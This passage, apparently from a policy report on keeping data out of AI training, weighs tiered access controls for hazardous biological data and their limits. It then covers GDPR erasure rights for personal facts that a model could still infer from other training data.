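At the higher levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers who trained a model there on the most hazardous data would not be able to export the model's weights.

The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can recall data that are already public. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers could appeal its decisions. The government would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

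More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The proposal would restrict only an estimated 1% or so of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to guess which viral data to exclude (Euronews, 2026).

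The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of data would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues also want narrow restrictions, so they and the report may disagree mainly about whether narrow restrictions would be enough. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is an open question whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls would have to cover other biological data too.

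Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposal might have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. The exemption for outbreaks would help only after officials had recognised the outbreak and lifted the restrictions.

Sorting datasets into levels one at a time also has the same weakness as filtering documents one at a time. In an April 2026 memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) warns that combining individually low-risk records could identify people or allow someone to reconstruct sensitive information. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual combinations of datasets. This could catch someone who requests several restricted datasets, but not someone who combines one of them with public data on their own computer.

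### Which data are worth restricting?

Withholding data achieves little if a model can infer the same information from public sources. The best data to withhold are measurements that are expensive to repeat and hard to predict from anything else, such as how much fish oil helped the patients in the Raynaud's trial.

Bloomfield and colleagues apply a similar idea to biology. They put more weight on functional data, which record what a virus does, than on its genetic sequence alone. They expect a sequence to be a poor guide to how a virus behaves because cells and organisms are so complex and noisy. If they are right, a model trained on public sequences couldn't easily reconstruct restricted laboratory results.

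Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and say they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from sequences alone. Some existing models already predict how well viruses function from such data.

The evidence so far is mixed. As the protein models grew, the filtered ones improved much less than the unfiltered ones at predictions about viral proteins, so restricting the data could preserve a gap in capability between them.

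Anthropic, however, reports that Opus 5 beat a simple application of ESM-2, a protein model trained on millions of sequences, at predicting which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would still assemble properly. Opus 5 did so without laboratory measurements for the test sequences and, in one version of the task, without help from a protein model.

The test suggests that ordinary papers can partly replace a table of measurements. It doesn't show that a model could do as well with an obscure virus, because scientists have written a great deal about this one and Opus 5 had presumably learned from that literature. Before restricting a dataset, regulators could train one model with it and another without it, then see how much of the difference in performance disappears when the second model can use the public literature.

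### Personal facts and the right to erasure

Developers also withhold facts to protect privacy, which the law may require. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people in the European Union the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some scientific research.

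The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, a definition that doesn't depend on whether a document states the information outright. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their partners' names for publication online. It ruled that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The ruling shows that EU law can protect a fact that readers have to infer, although the case wasn't about erasure or AI.

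Regulators have come closest to addressing deduction by AI models in a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract those data from it or obtain them by asking it questions. Developers have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Regulators may in some cases order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully.

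The opinion doesn't settle whether a developer that has erased one fact must also erase other facts that imply it. Suppose Camila Flores asks a developer to erase the fact that Wyatt Ross is her child. A model could still infer this from her marriage to Xavier Ross and the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The marriage is Camila's personal data, so she could ask the developer to erase that too. But the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father is mainly about two other people, who may want it to stay available. The law gives no simple rule for choosing which supporting fact to remove.

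A model's deduction could also be wrong, for example if Wyatt were Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The GDPR gives Camila a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the developer might find no false statement in the training data to correct.
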